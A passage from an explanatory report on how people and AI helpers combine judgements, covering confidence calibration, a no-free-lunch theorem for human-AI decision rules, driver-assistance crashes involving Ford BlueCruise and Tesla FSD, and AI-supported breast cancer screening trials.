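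Confident errors were part of the problem. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on agreement among its answers kept the wrong one. Adjusting the confidence scores improved calibration across all the datasets combined, but much less within each dataset, where a user with one kind of task would need it.

A flag can also come too late to protect the person's judgement. In one example about a trading program's report to its manager, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a rule to hand the case to people. Three people working alone had answered correctly, but all three who had seen Sonnet's list of suggestions answered wrongly. Deferral would have worked only if Sonnet had withheld that list. In a car, the warning also has to reach the driver early enough to act on.

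Finally, the person must do better than the AI on the flagged cases. In the earlier comparison by Xu and colleagues, people did no better than the AI on the questions it was least confident about, so handing those questions to people would not have reduced mistakes.

### Confidence on novel cases

An AI learns how far to trust its answers from past cases, so its confidence may mislead most when a new case is unlike them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which language models' confidence matched their accuracy less well on complex and unfamiliar tasks. New methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts confidence using some languages and tests it on others. The method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities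 the model assigns to its own words. But its statistical guarantee holds only when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of cases, where it would be most useful.

Better calibration on unfamiliar cases may not make an AI's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability measured by AUROC. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a rival training method had lower calibration error than CALIBER's own method on one set of unfamiliar factual questions, but also lower AUROC. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method raised AUROC by an average of only 1.31% on altered data.

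Confidence scores also miss errors of omission. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, fail to mention an unexpected hazard they could otherwise have reported. If a model checks an X-ray for fractures and never mentions a shadow on the lung, its high confidence in "no fracture" may be justified, but that score doesn't account for the shadow.

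### Why calibration is not enough

Even perfect calibration would not give us a safe rule for combining a person's judgement with an AI's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider two or more judges who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A fixed rule, such as averaging the probabilities or following the most confident judge, turns them into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge on any set of cases. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same judge. The one useful exception is that it may switch when another judge is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

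An invented set of 100 X-rays shows how sensible rules can fail:

| X-rays | Doctor's probability of a fracture | AI's probability of a fracture | Actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The doctor gives 50 X-rays an 80% chance of showing a fracture, and 40 of them do. The doctor gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them do. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, and so is the AI. If each calls a fracture whenever their probability is above 50%, each is right on 70 of the 100 X-rays. But when they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong, so following the more confident one gets only 60 right, as does averaging their probabilities.

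Someone with records of these cases would soon notice that disagreement meant no fracture, and could get 80 right. Calibration describes each judge separately, but a good rule depends on how the two behave together. Peng and colleagues say the theorem can be avoided with judges whose errors are independent, or with data on how the judges' answers relate to each other and to the truth. A hospital can't assume independent errors. It can collect such data, but some of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested were learned from data of this kind and still gained little.

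The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so a rule that can fail on some set of cases may still work well on the ones a hospital sees. The exception for certainty also has practical uses. Peng and colleagues give the example of tennis, where officials can leave line calls to a machine when its call is certain.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

People could also learn in advance where the AI tends to fail and decide when to distrust it. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, such lessons made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI's help, but not when they answered exam questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer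 it.

In one study, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating its errors, and the average improvement was large. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The study had no comparison group that went without the descriptions, and most participants were doctoral students in the field or their friends.

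Lessons like these work only if errors fall into recognisable groups. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which at least a third of a model's answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but users will also have fewer warnings to learn. The topics may also change with each new version. Even a user who correctly distrusts the AI still needs another way to find the answer.

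## Driver assistance: darkness, glare and stopped vehicles

A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can look at the X-ray again, but a driver may have only a few seconds to react. Cars have two kinds of helper. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the person and applies the brakes only if a crash is close and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. Partial automation reverses these roles. It steers within the lane and adjusts the speed to the traffic, while the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system fails to deal with something.

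Emergency braking matters only when the driver has already failed, so any crash it should have prevented is a failure by both driver and system. Because it rarely acts, drivers have little occasion to rely on it, and its record is mainly evidence about situations that are hard for both. Partial automation works for hours at a time, which tempts drivers to look away, so its crashes are better evidence about reliance and handover.

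### Pedestrians in the dark

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare identical cars with and without emergency braking for pedestrians. She allowed for headlight quality and for differences between drivers, such as age and gender. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes.

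If drivers behave the same in cars with and without the system, it prevented about 27 of every 100 crashes that drivers would otherwise have had. The effect varied widely among the nearly 650 crashes for which Cicchino had details of the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning. The system lowered the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and by 33% under street lights at dawn, at dusk or at night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

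Drivers also have more trouble in the dark. Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, although most driving happens by day. Alcohol, tiredness and speed account for some of those deaths, but drivers are also less likely to see someone in dark clothes at night. Emergency braking was therefore least useful in the conditions where drivers most needed it, which fits the claim that AI helpers fail where people most need help.

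However, the three-quarters figure includes deaths on lit streets, where the system did help, so it overstates the share of deaths that the system could not affect. Unlit roads are often fast ones, so the results for darkness and speed may partly reflect the same effect. The 650 crashes were also divided among several conditions, and there may have been too few in the dark to detect a modest benefit.

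One reason for the overlap is that most of these systems use a camera, which needs light as eyes do. IIHS tested eight small SUVs with a pedestrian dummy on a dark track, and most did clearly worse than in daylight. The exception was a Volkswagen that used only radar. It did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight by day. This supports the warning from Littlewood and colleagues that a partner with different weaknesses may have more of them. The two best cars at night had both camera and radar, but three others with both did no better than the two with only cameras.

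### Clothes that drivers see and sensors miss

Some cases that are easy for people are hard for the machine. Road workers wear reflective strips on their arms and legs because drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied its clothes and the street lighting. The table gives the average speed reduction with low-beam headlights, where 100% means the car stopped in time. The brighter street lighting, 20 lux, is the level US federal guidance recommends for crossings.

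| Car and added lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

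The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy in reflective strips. An attentive driver would not need automatic braking here, because the strips make the pedestrian easier to see, but a driver looking at a phone would have no backup. With a distracted driver in the Mazda, a road worker in reflective strips would be less protected than someone in black. The Subaru stopped in every run but one, so the problem is with particular products, not emergency braking in general.

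Drivers would also struggle to guess where these systems fail, because what is easier for a person is not always easier for the car. The Mazda slowed slightly less for white clothes when the road was brighter, and the Honda did better with white clothes at 10 lux (95%) than at 20.

### What newer tests show

The systems in the 2022 study came from cars of model years 2017 to 2020, and later ones are better in the dark. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four vehicles at 25 mph towards a robotic pedestrian. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news report on the results, puts the rate of avoided collisions at night at 60% in 2025, up from zero in 2019. High-visibility clothing still had inconsistent effects, sometimes improving avoidance and sometimes causing a complete loss of detection. A test of four cars at one moderate speed doesn't show how the whole fleet performs on a fast rural road,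 but a rise from zero to 60% is too large to dismiss. Darkness was hard for these systems partly because manufacturers had not yet worked on it.

Tests seem to have pushed carmakers to improve pedestrian braking in the dark. IIHS used to rate pedestrian braking only in daylight. It added a night-time rating after Cicchino's study, and says that carmakers have been responding to it. Vehicles that nobody rated have lagged. When IIHS (2026) first tested crash avoidance in cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, marginal and poor ratings were common, though at least one vehicle did well in each test. Similarly, Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models avoided collisions in the standard intersection tests, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

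Nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now come with automatic emergency braking, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), but what the braking must be able to do is less settled. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a rule requiring it to work at night and at much higher speeds, originally from September 2029 for most vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* moved that deadline back.

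### Two crashes into stopped cars

A stationary vehicle on a fast road is a hard case for partial automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, reconstructs two crashes into such vehicles in unusual detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they keep watching the road.

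The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate highway. Investigators could not establish why, though its driver had been drinking heavily. The Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March. A Toyota had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

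The machine's failure was predictable. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a vehicle the sensors had never detected moving. Radar easily mistakes a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge on a busy highway can cause a crash. The owner's manual warned of limits in general terms but did not mention this one. The separate emergency braking system had no such cut-off, but it acted only when camera and radar strongly agreed. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that level of confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

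According to the car's records from the Philadelphia crash, it was still tracking a moving car ahead two seconds before impact. It registered the stopped Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger braking, and requested a driver warning in the last 0.2 seconds. This car model had scored well in the standard tests, but those tests involved much lower speeds. For a stopped car ahead, the US government programme tested emergency braking at up to 25 mph and the European one at up to about 50 mph.

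Ford's choice to accept missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms is defensible if drivers can be relied on to catch what the system misses. It therefore matters whether these hazards were also too hard for people.

In both places, a driver just ahead had avoided the same obstacle. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet came upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes. The road was straight and well lit enough for an approaching driver to see the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds before reaching it. In Philadelphia, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved round the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. A curve in the road left about five seconds of clear view at the Ford's speed, and the Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time. Philadelphia was evidently a hard case for people as well, and San Antonio much less so, though two drivers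 are too few to show what share of drivers would have got past.

The Ford drivers were not in a state to do the same. In San Antonio, the driver was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. An eye-tracking camera recorded that he looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In Philadelphia, investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19, around twice the legal limit, and thought she was probably using a phone.

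The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. This explanation is persuasive for the San Antonio crash. Without lane-keeping, a driver who looked at a navigation screen for more than half of a 30-second stretch at 75 mph would probably have drifted out of the lane and noticed. The Philadelphia crash is harder to judge, because the driver's alcohol level alone could explain the lack of any reaction.

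The monitoring camera was supposed to catch the drivers' inattention, but it did so only partly. The system warned both drivers to watch the road in the 30 seconds before they crashed, and it warned the one in San Antonio twice, the second time eight seconds before the crash. But it counted only unbroken looks away of five seconds, and even a 0.4-second glance at the road reset the timer. The European rating scheme calls for a warning once glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30, and the count resets only after a two-second look at the road. In Philadelphia, the camera classed the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. When investigators had someone in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classed that as looking at the road too.

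### How long a driver needs

A driver who looks back at the road still needs time to recognise a hazard and act. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving them about two and a half seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds to respond on average and had no collisions, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and sometimes collided.

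Suppose a driver takes two seconds to respond and then brakes as hard as a modern car can on a dry road, using the NTSB's assumptions about braking. From 75 mph, the car needs about 430 feet to stop. The San Antonio driver had 1,300 feet, so he could have looked at the screen for several seconds and still stopped, provided that he then looked at the road for long enough. In Philadelphia, the car was traveling at 71 mph and needed about 400 of the 524 feet in view, which left a margin of a little over one second. At the 45 mph limit, it would have needed about 210 feet.

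The calculation underestimates how long real drivers need to respond, for two reasons. The people in that experiment were doing the driving, with their hands on the wheel and a recent sense of the traffic, and someone who has been watching a car drive itself may well need longer. They may also be slow to realize that the car ahead is stopped, because at a distance the only strong cue is that it appears to get bigger, and nobody expects a stopped car on an empty road late at night.

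Whether people notice a hazard depends heavily on whether they expect one. In one laboratory study that the NTSB describes, people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of hazards that were sudden and obvious. A stopped car that anyone would notice in a traffic jam can therefore be hard to notice at 3 am, when drivers don't expect one. Partial automation is unlikely to make drivers more watchful, because it gives them less to do.

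A helper can reduce the harm from a crash it doesn't prevent. The NTSB calculates that if emergency braking had begun 146 feet before the Honda, the Ford would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. One study of crash data estimates that the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Counting only whether the car and its driver avoided the collision would miss that difference.

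### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

A warning can help only if it leaves the driver time to act. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is partial automation that the driver must supervise, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver, much as an AI might flag its doubtful cases.

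NHTSA opened an investigation into that software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records included more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

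Glare and fog hinder both eyes and cameras, so drivers and driver-assistance systems probably struggle in some of the same conditions. A driver can usually tell that it is foggy, but not how badly the fog affects the cameras, and a car that keeps steering smoothly gives the impression that the system is working well. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July to Tesla, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to intervene. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies here almost word for word.

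Tesla has since changed the software. By its own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When the regulator opened the new stage, it did not yet know which cars had the update, and it is also concerned about the updated version. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents. In the July letter, the regulator asks for the intervals that matter most for a handover, such as how long the system took to detect fog or glare after it first appeared, and how long it then took to alert the driver.

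Tesla's answers could show whether a typical alert leaves the driver two seconds or ten, but they have been slow to arrive. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the individual crashes. By early December there was no sign of a recall or a decision to close the case. The nine crashes are good evidence that late warnings happen, but it is still unclear whether the system has a defect.

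### What crash reports leave out

A list of such crashes includes only cases where both the system and the driver failed, so it is an unreliable guide to where the system fails. If FSD brakes for a car in the fog, or the driver takes over in time, nobody files a report. The list also leaves out how many miles people drove with the system in each condition and how drivers without it would have fared on the same roads.

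An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose drivers using a system have 40 crashes over 90 million miles by day and 60 crashes over 10 million miles at night. Most of the crashes happen in the dark, so the system seems to fail there. Now suppose that drivers without it crash 0.4 times per million miles by day and 8 times per million miles at night. Over the same distances, they would have 36 crashes by day and 80 at night. The system therefore added 4 crashes by day and prevented 20 at night.

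Cicchino's pedestrian study avoids much of this problem because it compares cars with and without the system in the same light. Such comparisons are scarcer for partial automation. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars that had only crash avoidance systems. After allowing for visibility and other factors, IIHS found no lower crash rate with partial automation. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and the overall result doesn't show whether a benefit in some conditions cancelled out harm in others. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help measure exposure, but the totals wouldn't show how many miles were driven in fog.

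The reports are also incomplete. Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use during the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. Differences in the systems and in how much people use them may explain some of that gap, but the NTSB points to differences in how companies learn of crashes. Many Teslas transmit crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ranking manufacturers by these counts would penalise the one that detects its crashes best, although NHTSA suspects that even Tesla's records missed some.

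What happened inside the car is often unknown too. IIHS-HLDI, the institute together with its sister organisation for insurance data, reports that police records undercount cellphone use before crashes, so some distracted drivers will look like attentive ones who couldn't handle the situation. Companies also withhold details. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a live traffic lane. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the case was hard for the machine, the driver or both.

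### Inattention or lost skill?

None of this evidence shows that drivers have lost skill. The Ford drivers never tried to brake or steer, so the recordings don't show how well they could have. The studies of everyday use that the NTSB cites find that people pay less attention while partial automation is on, doing more things besides driving and looking away from the road for longer.

There are also reasons to expect basic driving skills to last. BlueCruise works hands-free only on selected highways, so its users still steer and brake on most other trips, and the pilots in the 747 simulator still flew well by hand despite far heavier automation. Those pilots did have trouble with navigation. The closest equivalent in driving is scanning a fast road and anticipating what other drivers will do, which people stop practising when the car handles the highway.

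To find out whether relying on driver assistance weakens people's own driving skills, researchers would have to test the same drivers with the system off, before and after a year of heavy use, and compare them with others who had driven unaided throughout. The test would need to include stopped cars at night as well as ordinary traffic, because drivers could keep their routine skills and still become slower to notice a stopped car.

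## Medical decision support: difficult cancers and deteriorating patients

In breast screening, many people can read the same mammogram, and biopsies and follow-up later show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore measure how hard each cancer is for people to find without software, then check whether the software helps them find it.

### One trial, two opposite effects

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a 1990s program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They read every mammogram twice, once with the program's marks (called prompts) and once without, in random order.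 The original trial had found that prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity (the share of cancers the readers recalled) or specificity (the share of women without cancer they did not recall).

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that this average hid effects in opposite directions. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts, which was zero for 18 of the 60 cancers. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They then used a regression to estimate the chance of a correct recall, with and without prompts, for each combination of ability and difficulty. The results suggested splitting the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5 and the readers at a score of 0.65.

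The program's prompts gave a little help to the 44 readers with lower scores on the 45 easier cancers, which most readers found anyway. Their sensitivity on these cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The prompts seem to have harmed the performance of the six best readers on the 15 difficult cancers, which most readers missed. Sensitivity in this group fell by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

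The table shows how readers did without prompts, and how the program did alone.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the 44 other readers | 90% | 29% |
| Found by the six best readers | 92% | 40% |
| Correctly marked by the program | 82% | 27% |

The program correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones, so the same cancers were hard for the program and for unaided readers. If their errors were unrelated within the easier group and within the difficult group, about 14% of the cancers would be missed by both, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated overall. Another table in the paper lists 45 correct marks for the program instead of 41, but even if all four extra marks were on difficult cancers, it would have found only eight of the 15.

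The evidence for shared difficulty is stronger than the evidence that prompts harmed the best readers. Those six readers made 89 decisions about difficult cancers without prompts, so a drop of 14.5 points is about 13 decisions. The team chose both dividing lines after seeing the results and called the analysis exploratory. People selected for a high score also tend to do worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues think this mattered little because a reader's score was only weakly related to the share of cancers the reader found. They found no significant effect in either group when they looked separately at the cancers the program had marked correctly and those it had missed. The trial therefore can't show that wrong or missing prompts caused the drop.

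### What happened when the program missed most of the cancers

Two earlier experiments by the same team are more informative about wrong prompts. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which ImageChecker had missed. It had marked 11 of those 20 only in the wrong place and left the other nine unmarked. Twenty readers who saw the cases with prompts found 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts, who found 68%.

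| Cancers, by what the program did | Found without prompts | Found with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 46% | 21% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks. The readers who saw prompts had all used the program in the earlier trial, where it found most cancers and placed many false marks, so a mammogram without marks may have looked reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon, while others noticed an abnormality and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. The second group would have been using the program to judge whether a feature was cancer, although its makers had designed it only to point out features that a reader might overlook.

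The two groups contained different people, and the team could not assign them at random. The readers with prompts also recalled slightly fewer women without cancer, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, but that would not easily explain why the gap was so large for unmarked cancers. Lower qualifications probably don't explain the gap either, because 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but when the team left out six of these, the gap remained, at 73% without prompts and 61% with them.

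The table also allows a comparison of shared difficulty with reliance. Without prompts, about 29% of the 30 cancers were missed by both the reader and the program, compared with 21% expected if their errors were unrelated. With prompts, the joint failure rate was 41%, compared with 32% expected at the new miss rates. The excess was therefore about seven percentage points without prompts and nine with them, so most of it was present without prompts. The small increase understates the possible harm from reliance, though, because readers with prompts missed more cancers overall, which also raises the rate expected by chance.

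The study deliberately used an unrealistic mix of cases, in which the program missed two-thirds of the cancers. In ordinary use it would miss far fewer, so any harm would also be far rarer.

### Do current systems miss the same cancers?

Current systems can be tested on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after readers judge a screening mammogram clear and before the next one is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, some were present but invisible, and some had not yet developed, so no reader or AI could be expected to find them all.

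Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the commercial system Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Two radiologists had already read each examination without AI. Transpara scores examinations from 1 to 10, and the newer version gave about 11% of them the top score.

| | Older version | Newer version |
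|---|---|---|
| Top score among 737 cancers that readers found | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Top score among 200 interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The system was much better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found than interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. The update improved its overall accuracy, but the improvement was in cancers radiologists were already catching. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it. A hospital that judged the update by its overall accuracy would have expected more benefit for women with interval cancers than the data show.

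Still, the newer version gave the top score to 89 cancers that two radiologists had missed. Random scoring would have given it to about 21. But a high score doesn't mean the system had spotted the tumour, because it may have reacted to something elsewhere in the image.

In two smaller studies, radiologists looked again at the old mammograms. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed Swiss interval cancers with normal mammograms and gave them to three radiologists who did not know where the cancers were. A different AI system could read 119 of the cancers. The radiologists judged that 37 of these had visible signs that warranted further investigation, which suggests that the original readers had overlooked them. The AI gave 51% of those 37 a score of 50 or more out of 100. The radiologists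 saw no such signs in the other 82, and the AI scored only 13% of them that high, which is no higher than its false alarm rate among women without cancer.

Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, checked whether the AI had marked the right spot on tomosynthesis images, which combine X-rays from several angles. Reviewers who knew where each tumour was judged that eight of 46 interval cancers had been obvious on the screening images, and the AI had marked five of these correctly. It also marked ten of the 19 cancers that had left fainter signs, but only one of the other 19, for which the reviewers could see no reason to recall the woman. An earlier study they cite, of ordinary mammograms, found 37 correct marks on cancers that reviewers had judged to show no such signs. AI may therefore sometimes detect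 signs that experts cannot see, but how often seems to vary a great deal between studies.

These results suggest that an AI is quite likely to help when the signs of a cancer are visible but a tired or hurried reader overlooks them. The reader and the AI tend to miss the same cancers when the image contains little or no sign of the tumour.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* found that AI and radiologists missed many of the same cancers. It compared AI with radiologists' original readings of mammograms for 454 new cancers in the opposite breast. Radiologists missed 211 and the AI missed 183. Both missed 145, compared with about 85 if their errors had been unrelated. The correlation between their errors (φ) was about 0.54, higher than the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and language models on other tasks. Many of these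 cancers may have been almost invisible on a mammogram, since doctors found them by ultrasound, MRI or other means. Even so, the AI found 66 of the 211 that radiologists had missed.

The remaining errors of AI and human readers seem to differ by tumour size. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* describes 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers missed, but not both. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those people missed. A French experiment, described below, also found that the cancers its AI missed were smaller on average. If this pattern is general, it might help radiologists to search for small tumours even when the AI finds nothing, but both samples are too small to justify a rule.

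### Better screening results with AI

On average, current systems are at least as good as individual human readers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared one commercial AI with 1,258 British readers on test sets of challenging cases. With its threshold set to produce as many false alarms as the average reader, the AI failed to locate and flag 30 of 328 tumours, compared with 55 for the average reader. The AI's manufacturer funded the study but had no part in producing it.

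A larger British study used mammograms from women screened by the National Health Service (NHS) in 2015 and 2016. Imperial College London reports that the final analysis included 115,973 scans, with 39 months of follow-up. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that the company's AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also detected 25% of the interval cancers that the original pair of readers had missed.

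If these detections had led to recalls, they would have prevented many joint failures. But the AI's answers came years later and did not affect anyone's care, and a radiologist might have rejected some of them. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* notes that a human and an AI needed a third expert to settle disagreements more often than two humans did. More disagreements give that expert more chances to correct mistakes, but also more work.

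The best evidence about actual decisions comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software helped determine whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

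| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but the fall could be due to chance. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and held across levels of breast density, including in dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. The AI group had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, although the researchers did not test those differences. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

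These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI support must make screening worse on the cases that matter. If radiologists had relied on the AI so much that they overlooked its mistakes, there should have been more interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity doesn't directly measure a reduction in missed cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding extra cancers raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The published figures imply that screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. The trial also compares whole screening systems, so a benefit for most women could hide some cases in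 which a wrong AI score misled a radiologist.

A larger trial may narrow the uncertainty. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the NHS has begun recruiting for a study called EDITH and will invite nearly 700,000 women. If enough of them take part, the trial could detect a fall in interval cancers as small as the one in Sweden.

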